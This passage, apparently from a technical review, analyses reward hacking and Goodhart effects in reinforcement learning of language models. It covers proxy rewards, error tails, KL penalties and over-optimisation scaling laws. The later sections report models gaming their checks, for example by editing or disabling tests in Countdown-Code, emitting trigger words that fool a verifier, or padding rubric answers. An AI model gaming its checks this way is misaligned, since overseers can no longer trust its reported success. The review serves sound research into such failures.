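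In their model, an untrained agent is fairly safe. An untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies on the floor, achieving little good or harm. A superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen goal would be far more dangerous, because it could rearrange the world to achieve that goal. The team calls performance catastrophic when it falls below a chosen threshold between the untrained robot's performance and the superintelligent robot's. Their later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, adds that a robot that knocks over a vase is not catastrophic, even though it leaves its owners worse off than having no robot.

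The theorem concerns how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain for the agent to stay above the threshold. The minimum, in bits, is

(1/p) × D.

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is a KL divergence between two coin flips, one with a probability of heads equal to the threshold and the other with a probability of heads slightly above the value of pursuing an unrelated goal.

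The proxy acts as a ranked list of outcomes, and the agent takes the first one it can reach. If it can reach only one outcome in a million, the designer must put roughly a million good outcomes at the top of the list to be reasonably confident that the first reachable one is good. The designer therefore needs enough information to identify good outcomes across the whole list.

The size of this requirement depends on the threshold, the second coin's value and p. With a threshold of 0.5 and a value of 0.01 for the second coin, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, which would fit in a 0.3-megabyte file. But Marklund and colleagues consider a much larger case, an agent that maintains a company's software, where one outcome is an entire history of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one such outcome might take terabytes, and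 that the list might need millions or billions of them. These figures are illustrations, not measurements of a real system.

The proof assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. Reward models are useful because they do generalise between similar outcomes. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. The team argues that the required information could still be enormous, since outcomes in the same group may be reachable under the same conditions.

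The theorem also assumes that an outcome's value is unrelated to whether the agent can reach it. That is questionable in a world people have already arranged to suit themselves. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* itself notes that an agent's starting state usually contains information about human preferences.

Marklund and colleagues find that a less capable optimiser can be useful even with a poor proxy. No matter how little information the designer can supply, some proxy with a limited amount of optimisation does better than the best uninformed policy, as long as the best uninformed policies are not all equally good in practice. They also describe most known examples of reward hacking as benign. Their result therefore supports a claim about fixed goals and nearly unlimited capability. It does not show that each exploit by a present-day model makes it fail an attempt that would otherwise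 have succeeded, and they leave open whether a model with frozen weights would pursue such a goal.

### When a wrong reward speeds up learning

A reward error is any difference between the proxy reward and the true reward for an output. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies these errors by how they affect the increase in true reward under policy gradient, the main family of reinforcement-learning methods for language models. Harmful errors slow or reverse the increase, benign errors barely affect it, and beneficial errors speed it up.

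In the simplest version of their model, the policy has an internal score for every possible output and converts these scores into probabilities. Training changes each score at a rate equal to

the output's probability × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

Outputs that earn more than the average gain, and the policy reinforces them faster if it already produces them often.

This explains why many errors are benign. Suppose the average reward is 0 and a bad answer that deserves −1 receives −0.5. The answer is still below average, so its score falls. An error also has little effect if the policy almost never produces the affected output. But that guarantee holds only for a fixed length of training, and the longer the training, the rarer the output has to be. A rare exploit that is unimportant in a short run could therefore become common in a longer one.

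If a proxy gives a bad output a higher reward than the best output, the policy may learn to produce the bad one. A smaller overestimate can also do harm. If a common bad output earns a middling proxy reward, training can first make it more common and only much later shift toward the best output.

The same delay occurs when the reward for a mediocre output is accurate. In one of the team's simulations, the best output had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all others had −1. With these rewards, suppose a policy initially produces the best output 1 percent of the time, the mediocre one 30 percent of the time and each of 69 bad outputs 1 percent of the time. The table gives the initial rate of change of each score under the true reward and under a proxy that gives the mediocre output −1 instead of 0.8.

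| Output | Initial probability | Rate under the true reward | Rate under the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | +0.014 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 30% | +0.372 | −0.006 |
| Each bad output | 1% | −0.006 | −0.0002 |

Under the true reward, the mediocre output's score grows about 26 times as fast as the best output's. Since the probabilities must add up to 100 percent, the best output at first becomes less likely, even though its score is rising. Once the policy produces the mediocre output almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8. The best output is then only 0.2 above average and extremely rare, so learning nearly stops. Under the proxy, only the best output is above average, so training makes it more likely from the start.

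Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start of training. The proof covers a single prompt, a simple kind of policy and exactly calculated updates, whereas real training handles many prompts and estimates its updates from samples. Their main theorem also assumes that reinforcing one output doesn't directly change the score of another. If the best and mediocre outputs share features, learning the mediocre one may not hinder learning the best one.

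Experiments with language models showed a similar effect. The team asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to follow two formatting instructions at once. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit sometimes led the model to learn only the easier one, while the stricter reward led it to learn both. In other cases, partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

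The classification doesn't yet predict results reliably. The team trained four language models with 13 reward models each and tested whether a measure that ignored errors that were probably harmless could identify the best reward models. This measure usually did better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with how much the trained models improved stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

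In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) derives an exact condition for a different training method, which keeps successful attempts and trains the policy to imitate them. If success is defined correctly, exact imitation never lowers the success rate, but it may barely raise it. For example, if a policy chooses equally often between two actions that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time, one round of training raises its success rate from 50 to 50.005 percent.

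A proxy definition of success can produce a larger gain than the correct definition if it separates good actions from bad ones more sharply. Russo proves that, for a single decision, the ratio of the proxy's gain to the correct definition's gain equals the proxy's relative sharpness times its correlation with the true values of the actions. For example, a proxy that is three times as sharp and has a correlation of 0.6 produces 1.8 times the gain. A proxy with a negative correlation makes the policy worse.

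Russo's example has 100 actions. Ninety-nine have an average reward of 0.5 but often produce results near 0 or 1, and the other reliably produces about 0.9. The proxy counts a result as a success if it exceeds a threshold. With a moderately high threshold, training on the proxy favours the reliable action and works better than training on the correct reward. A very high threshold makes the policy worse because it favours the volatile actions, which sometimes produce results close to 1.

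### Errors that a policy cannot exploit

Even a reward as inaccurate as a coin flip can sometimes improve a model. In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. This seemed to suggest that the reward's accuracy hardly mattered.

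Later work does not support such a general conclusion. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems. Qwen may also have already seen the older MATH-500 problems. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with uninformative rewards makes Qwen retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

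Memorisation cannot explain every gain from random rewards, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found such gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained versions of OLMo 2 saved at different stages of its training. The version from the end of general training initially solved 2.5 percent of the problems. Correct rewards raised this by an average of 79.5 percentage points, and random rewards by 4.3. A slightly later version, which had begun training on more specialised material, started at 13.5 percent and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards.

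The eight runs behind that average varied widely. Four finished between 59 and 77.5 percent and accounted for most of the gain. Across the 12 versions from this later stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributed such gains to the accuracy of the starting model, since a stronger model produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. To test this, Mao and colleagues trained the earlier and later versions on the same saved responses with the same random rewards. When the responses came from the later version, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Both received rewards for the same wrong answers, so the difference must come from something else about the starting model.

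The instruction in the prompt also mattered. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one version's score rose from 20.5 percent to 68.5 percent in its best run. Without the instruction, its score never exceeded 23 percent. They suggest that the prompt brings out useful behaviour and that random updates sometimes strengthen it by chance.

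If a fair coin flip decides the reward, every response has the same expected reward, so no policy can exploit it. Such a reward is unhackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, even though it is wrong half the time. Training on it can still reduce accuracy, as it did for some versions of OLMo 2, but the loss comes from undirected changes to the model, not from exploiting the reward's errors.

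A verifier that is almost always right can still be exploited if one particular phrase always makes it accept a wrong answer. Training can reinforce the phrase only if the model sometimes produces it. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking even after priming, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

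## How the pattern of reward errors shapes the path of true reward

The damage an error in the reward can do depends on its size and on which outputs it favours. To study this, we can write the proxy reward of an output as

M = G + error

where G, the goal, is the output's true reward. Now imagine drawing many outputs from the starting policy and keeping only those with a proxy reward above some threshold. Raising the threshold is a simple model of optimising harder. The proxy reward of the remaining outputs has to rise, but their average G may rise, stall or fall, because an output can pass a high threshold through real quality or through a large error in its favour.

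### Four possible outcomes

The four outcomes that Majka and El-Mhamdi define describe what happens to the remaining outputs as the threshold approaches the highest possible proxy reward.

| Outcome | Correlation between proxy and goal | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Fades to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
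| Strong | Not specified | Falls to its minimum |

The weak outcome includes both goals that level off just below their maximum and goals that rise and then lose everything they gained.

Older work defines "weak" and "strong" Goodhart's law differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, called the law weak when the correlation among the remaining outputs is close to zero and strong when it is negative. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimising general-purpose AI, uses the same definitions. If a goal's value rises and then falls back towards its starting average, the decline can count as strong under the older definition, but the result counts as weak under the newer one.

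### Normally distributed errors

Suppose the goal and the error both follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curves, with a mean of zero. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. A negative c means that the proxy tends to underrate good outputs and overrate bad ones. For each extra point of proxy reward, the average goal then changes by

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

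| a | b | c | Change in goal per point of proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 1 | −1.5 | +1.25 |
| 1 | 4 | −1.5 | −0.25 |

With equal variances and no covariance, half of each gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward. A larger error variance reduces that share, but true reward still rises. In the third row, the error partly cancels true reward, so true reward has to rise by more than one point to raise the proxy by one. In the fourth row, true reward falls as soon as the proxy starts to rise.

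Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the goal rises without limit if its variance exceeds that of the error. The second and fourth rows both break this condition, yet the goal still rises in the second. The direction depends on whether a + c is positive, that is, whether the proxy and the goal correlate positively before any optimisation. A proxy like the one in the fourth row would fail the correlation condition in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking.

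When goals and errors are normally distributed, the goal changes by the same amount with each additional point of proxy reward, so it cannot first rise and then fall.

When true reward rises, the outcome is benign, even though the correlation between proxy and true reward fades. It fades because the remaining outputs have proxy rewards bunched just above the threshold, while their true rewards stay widely spread. In the first row, the correlation starts at 0.71 and falls to about 1.4 divided by the threshold when the threshold is high. A weak correlation among top-scoring outputs is therefore poor evidence that further optimisation has stopped helping.

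### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a *light tail* if the probability of exceeding a value shrinks at least as fast as some exponential curve as that value grows, and a *heavy tail* if it shrinks more slowly than every exponential curve. Normal distributions have light tails. For a heavy tail, suppose the error is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³. An error above 20 is still one-eighth as likely as an error above 10.

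The tail of the error distribution determines how an output probably reached a high score. Suppose the goal has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and an output has a proxy reward of 10. If the error has the same normal distribution as the goal, a goal of 5 and an error of 5 are about 70 billion times as likely as a goal of 0 and an error of 10. With the heavy-tailed error, a goal of 0 and an error of 10 are about 17,000 times as likely as 5 and 5.

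| Proxy reward | Average goal with the normal error | Average goal with the heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove how average true reward changes as optimization of the proxy increases. If the error is independent of the true reward, heavy-tailed, and sufficiently heavier-tailed than the true reward, average true reward returns to its value under the starting policy. If the independent error has a tail lighter than every exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, average true reward grows without limit. The "catastrophe" in the first case is that the policy loses all its improvement in true reward, though it ends up no worse on average than it began.

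Task success does have an upper limit, since no policy can succeed on more than 100 percent of attempts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied a limited goal of this kind, spread evenly between 0 and 1. What happens to it depends on which outputs drop out as the threshold rises:

- With a normal error, each increase removes a larger fraction of the low-goal outputs, which needed larger errors to pass. The average goal keeps rising.
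- With an exponential error, each increase eventually removes the same fraction at every goal level. The average goal stops changing.
- With a power-law error, such as the 1/x³ example, each increase eventually removes a larger fraction of the high-goal outputs. The average goal peaks and falls back to 0.5, its value without optimisation.

A high initial correlation between proxy and goal gives little protection against power-law errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations suggest that a correlation of 0.9 does not justify keeping fewer than the top 49 percent of outputs, and that keeping only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are a rough guide. When they gave the goal a power-law tail as well, the harm appeared only under much stricter selection, at around the top one in 4 million. When the goal's tail was heavier than the error's, the correlation among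 the top outputs approached 1.

### Errors that depend on the goal

Independence is a strong assumption, because a scorer may well make different mistakes on good and bad outputs. Without it, true reward can end up far below where it started. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true reward, but has a heavier tail for worse outputs. As the threshold rises, very bad outputs with enormous errors come to dominate those that pass it, and the average true reward falls without limit.

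Giving the error a lighter tail doesn't always help either. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a goal that cannot fall below zero, paired with a power-law error that tends to be largest when the goal is smallest. As the threshold rises, the average goal falls towards its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. For example, doubling a high threshold cuts the average goal to a quarter of its previous value with one tail setting, and to a sixteenth with a lighter tail.

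Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy's errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true reward. The proxy scores very good and very bad outputs exactly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. Nearly all the outputs that score above a high threshold are therefore mediocre ones whose proxy scores are too high, even though much better outputs exist. A developer who checked only whether the proxy was right on average would miss the problem.

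### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers use a KL penalty to try to keep the policy where the proxy is accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when proxy rewards have a heavy tail, because a policy can raise its average proxy reward by occasionally producing outputs with extremely high proxy reward, even if it does so very rarely.

Suppose the starting policy's proxy rewards follow the 1/x³ rule, so that one output in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs 1 percent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average proxy reward by about 15 points at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If it instead produces outputs scoring above a million, and does so once in 100,000 attempts, the gain is about the same but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If these high scores come from errors in the proxy, the true reward barely changes in either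 case.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models and found rewards consistent with light tails. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring string 1 percent of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so a heavy tail could still exist outside it.

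Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on outputs whose probability has increased by a large factor. They prove that limiting this divergence limits how far the proxy reward can rise, for a class of distributions that includes some with heavy tails but excludes power laws. In their experiments, the proxy and gold rewards stayed closer together than under a KL penalty. Limiting the proxy reward prevents one kind of failure but does not guarantee that the true reward rises.

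### The over-optimisation experiments

The standard picture of over-optimisation comes from 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues. The gold reward was the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The team trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised language models against the proxies.

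Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R the gain in gold reward. Two formulas fitted the results:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the strength of the initial gain and β that of the later decline. The team fitted both numbers separately for each method. They proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula fails near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

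From the formulas, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples per answer, and returns to its starting level at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million. A developer using best-of-n could easily go past the peak and still have a better system than at the start.

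Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold rewards, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty increased the proxy reward at a given divergence without increasing the gold reward, so it had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

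Independent, normally distributed errors would have made the gold reward rise throughout, so they cannot explain its decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped being useful. Kwa and colleagues reach a similar view after finding light tails in the open reward models they tested. Independent errors with light tails should not cause a decline, so they suspect that the errors depend on the quality of the response. They could not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

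The gold reward in these experiments is the output of a larger model. A fall means that this model scores the responses lower, but people might judge them differently. The gold model may also make some of the same mistakes as the proxies, in which case the measured decline would be too small. The curves show an average preference score rather than a success rate, so they do not show how many tasks the policies stopped completing or could no longer complete.

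### Later scaling laws

*Direct alignment* methods train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without first training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these methods on summarising Reddit posts, using three model sizes and seven strengths of KL constraint. It measured how often GPT-4 preferred each model's summaries to those in the dataset.

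The win rate again tended to rise and then fall as the models moved further from their starting points. With loose constraints, the models often performed best after only a quarter of the training data. But the largest model trained with a method called IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic curve in d, the form of their formula for best-of-n, so we can tell little about the cause of a decline from a good fit.

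Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, it grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log N, K)

where N is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log N, more optimisation brings no further benefit unless the developer also collects more data. Data help slowly, too. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log N, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41 percent.

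To test the formula, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward achieved at any level of optimisation. When the labels had no noise, the formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy, a simple logarithm did almost as well. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, so they did not test whether the formula holds when training changes the model.

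Their proof also includes a proxy that never causes over-optimisation. It gives each response the average gold reward implied by the comparison data, so a policy's expected proxy reward always equals its expected gold reward. The two rise together until the information in the data runs out. Too little data can therefore make gold reward level off without making it fall. A fall requires a proxy that was wrongly inferred from the data, for example by extending a pattern too far.

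### The paths of best-of-n

For best-of-n, the path depends on how true reward changes as proxy rank rises. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) replaces each proxy score with its rank among the starting policy's outputs, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The paper derives four paths from whether true reward rises or falls at each end of this ranking.

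| True reward near the bottom of the ranking | True reward near the top | Path as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with rank | Rises with rank | Steady gain |
| Rises with rank | Falls with rank | Gain, then loss |
| Falls with rank | Falls with rank | Immediate loss |
| Falls with rank | Rises with rank | Loss, then gain |

Khalaf and colleagues call the rise and fall of true reward "inevitable" for methods like best-of-n, but their own table includes a case where it rises steadily. Their claim that the path can turn at most once for any bounded true reward is also too general. It holds if true reward changes direction at most once along the proxy's ranking, but more complicated patterns can produce more turns.

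Suppose responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy are correct, as are those in the top 0.1 percent, and all others are wrong. A single draw is correct 40 percent of the time. Best-of-3 raises this to 61 percent because it usually avoids the bottom half. Best-of-30 lowers it to 7 percent because it usually picks a wrong answer between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles. With 10,000 draws, the chosen answer is almost always correct. A developer who tested only up to 30 draws would see an ordinary case of over-optimisation.

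Proxy errors at the top of the ranking can lower true reward even if the proxy is accurate everywhere else. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relationship between proxy and true reward for only the top 5 percent of 60,000 responses. From about n = 50, a method that chose at random while favouring high scores earned about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. However, choosing how strongly to favour high scores requires some true or gold rewards, which the proxy was supposed to replace.

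*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) applies similar reasoning to problems with right and wrong answers. Suppose the proxy scores of correct answers and of wrong answers each follow a normal distribution. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers have a wider spread, best-of-n first becomes more accurate and then less so. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

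n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, this happens at about 7 samples. With the same difference in means, but standard deviations that differ by 0.25, it happens at about 3,000. Past that point, wrong answers win more and more often, and accuracy can fall below that of a single draw. Accuracy can fall even though both distributions have light tails, because the size of the proxy's errors depends on whether the answer is correct.

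### What optimisation pressure leaves open

Harder optimisation makes outputs with the highest proxy rewards more likely, so errors among those outputs matter most. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a study of rubric-based rewards, finds that a proxy that is inaccurate for the best responses can look acceptable at a small KL divergence and fail badly at a larger one. Success under light optimisation is therefore weak evidence that a proxy will work under heavy optimisation.

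The amount of optimisation doesn't determine whether the true reward falls. Wahi notes that best-of-n never lowers the true reward if the proxy's only error is to add the same bonus to every output, because the outputs are still ranked correctly. The policy's distance from its starting point doesn't determine whether the true reward falls either, and neither does the fact that almost every imperfect proxy is hackable.

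The tails of the error distribution matter less when the reward is only pass or fail. Suppose 50 of a model's 100 attempts are correct and pass the tests, 10 are wrong and pass, and 40 are wrong and fail. Keeping only the passing attempts raises the success rate from 50 to 83 percent, and there is no stricter threshold that could lower it again. Reinforcement learning can go further, because it changes which kinds of passing attempts the model makes. Wrong attempts that pass earn the same reward as correct ones, and in some training runs they become dominant and measured task success collapses.

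## How exploitation can take the place of solving the task

A programming model may be able to pass its tests by fixing the bug or by editing the tests. Both earn the same reward, so the reward alone does not determine which one training will favour. Exploits can displace solutions by taking probability away from them, by removing the incentive to learn them, or by using up the response length and effort that solutions need.

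### Probability moves from solutions to exploits

Suppose a model solves a puzzle in 10 percent of its attempts, passes by using an exploit in 70 percent, and fails in the other 20 percent. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.8. In the training rule that Shang and colleagues analysed, each output's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times its reward minus the average reward, with the subtraction done first.

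| Attempt | Probability | Reward | Change in score | Change in probability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution | 10% | 1 | +0.02 | −0.5 |
| Exploit | 70% | 1 | +0.14 | +5.0 |
| Failure | 20% | 0 | −0.16 | −4.6 |

The exploit's score rises seven times as fast as the solution's, so the solution becomes less likely even though it earns full reward every time. If the solution had started at 70 percent and the exploit at 10 percent, the exploit would have become less likely instead.

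Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a variant of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that if several correct approaches earn the same reward under GRPO, the one that was most likely at the start eventually replaces the others. The mathematics uses only the rewards, so the same holds when one of the rewarded approaches is an exploit.

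Solutions often have a further disadvantage, because a model may have to commit to an approach before it is clear whether the approach will work. If genuine attempts pass 60 percent of the time and an exploit always passes, genuine attempts receive less reward on average than the exploit however common they are, so training keeps making them rarer. The pass rate climbs from 60 to 100 percent while task success falls from 60 percent towards zero. The exploit has no such advantage on a puzzle that the model always solves.

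Random errors in the reward do not cause exploitation to replace solving the task in this way. Let J be the share of correct answers that a checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If it accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 40 percent of wrong ones, J is 0.5. Rad and colleagues show that if both shares stay constant and J is positive, correct answers eventually replace wrong ones, provided the model sometimes produces correct answers. Errors only slow learning, with a J of 0.5 roughly doubling the number of training steps. When they added random errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python, its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

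The share of wrong answers that an exploitable checker accepts rises as the policy learns to produce the kind that pass. It can start at 1 percent and end near 100 percent.

### Full reward leaves nothing to learn from

GRPO compares each response's reward with the rewards of the other responses to the same question, so if all four responses earn 1, the update is zero. A policy that earns full reward on every attempt without solving the task therefore stops learning to solve it.

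Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, demonstrated this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, which started at about 20 percent accuracy and reached about 90 percent with an exact checker. When the checker also accepted answers that were close, it was accepting almost all of the models' wrong answers by about step 50. The models' accuracy had risen by then, but it levelled off between its starting level and the level reached with exact checking.

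Other errors in the checker did reverse the models' progress. In one pair of experiments, the checker accepted any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models opened with it and did the arithmetic much as before, and accuracy again levelled off. When the word was "python", they learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. One response gave about −33.05 for the sum above, whose correct answer is 79.637.

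To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured whether responses containing a trigger were better or worse than average before training had made the trigger common. They repeated the experiment with many three-token sequences as triggers. Sequences that were common at the start and tended to accompany wrong answers led to collapse, while those that accompanied correct answers usually led to a plateau. Rare sequences that accompanied wrong answers tended to disappear, because the reward for correct answers made them less likely.

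The team then replaced the faulty checker with the exact one on some training steps. In the runs that had levelled off, using the exact checker on one step in ten restored most of the lost progress. The models usually kept the trigger, so the faulty checker still accepted nearly everything, but they also learned the arithmetic. They had lacked a reward for solving the sums; the exploit had not prevented them from doing so. In the runs that collapsed, using the exact checker on one step in ten only slowed the decline, and it took one in two to prevent it.

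A checker's overall error rate does not predict which of these outcomes will occur. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer with one that accepted them on both sides. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start, but accuracy ended up lower with it. The researchers suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

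Ordinary test suites can contain many errors without causing exploitation to take the place of solving the task. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained three small programming models on 250 Python tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or roughly a hundred extra tests per task, with five paired runs for each model. For the main model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, training on the original tests gave 8.37 points more training reward, but the resulting models scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks. Zhang could rule out a gap of more than 0.75 points with 95 percent confidence.

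A wrong program and a right one that pass in the same group earn the same reward, so the update favours neither. In about 12 percent of the groups with any passing program, every passing program was wrong, so the update favoured wrong code. Even so, the share of passing programs that were wrong did not grow. Zhang found that the untrained models already made the same mistakes. On the task with the most persistent errors, the 55 passing programs that an audit confirmed as wrong were all different, so there was no single habit, such as writing "python", for training to spread.

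This is good evidence that rewarding wrong answers need not displace right ones, but the experiment could hardly have shown a large loss of learning, because even with the stronger tests the main model gained fewer than three points on new tasks from the same source. In the arithmetic experiments, by contrast, clean training raised accuracy by about 70 points.

### Competition for length and effort

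Opening a response with "Certainly" uses only one word. Other exploits take up much more of the response, and the policy may have to leave out something useful to fit them in.

Long answers to rubric-graded questions may be an example. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong language model as the judge. They checked the results with a panel of three more capable models. The panel unanimously rejected 39 percent of the medical criteria that the weak judge newly credited early in training, and 65 percent by the end. With the weak judge, the model's score on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions, peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of what it had gained. With the strong judge, the score kept rising to 0.316.

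Using a strong judge did not remove the length problem. Its rubrics mostly rewarded responses for including particular content, and the model's answers became more complete but less concise, less relevant and less factually correct. Judges that did not use the rubrics preferred the model as it was before training. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the criteria that improved most were associated with longer answers that made more claims, which gives a model more chances to be wrong. They did not train a version with answer length held fixed, so competition for space is a plausible but unproven cause of the decline.

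Effort can matter similarly when responses have a maximum length. A long search for a solution may reach the limit before it succeeds and get no reward, whereas a line of code that disables the test always fits.

### Countdown-Code

In Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues gave models a choice between searching for a solution and disabling the test. The model receives several numbers and must combine them, using each exactly once, to reach a target. One file contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another contains the test. The model returns both files and may change either.

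The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 if the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers, and the models never receive it during training. Unlike the gold rewards in most experiments with language models, this true reward is exact, because arithmetic can check whether the expression is correct. An attempt on these puzzles counts as a hack only if it earns the proxy reward but fails the puzzle.

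The team first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 4,000 puzzles. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit the files. The other six got better at the puzzles, although they had access to the same loophole throughout.

In the next experiment, the models first learned to imitate a stronger model's answers, a common step before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2 percent of these, or fewer than 200, were cheats. After this fine-tuning the models still almost never cheated, but several began to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not learned to exploit the files without this step, ended with exploit rates above 96 percent. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated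 after the same training, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 percent.

The 96.3 percent figure for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct applies when the model always chooses its most probable next word. When it sampled words according to their probabilities, as models do during training, the rate was 85 percent, so the exploit had become its usual answer, but it still sometimes gave others.

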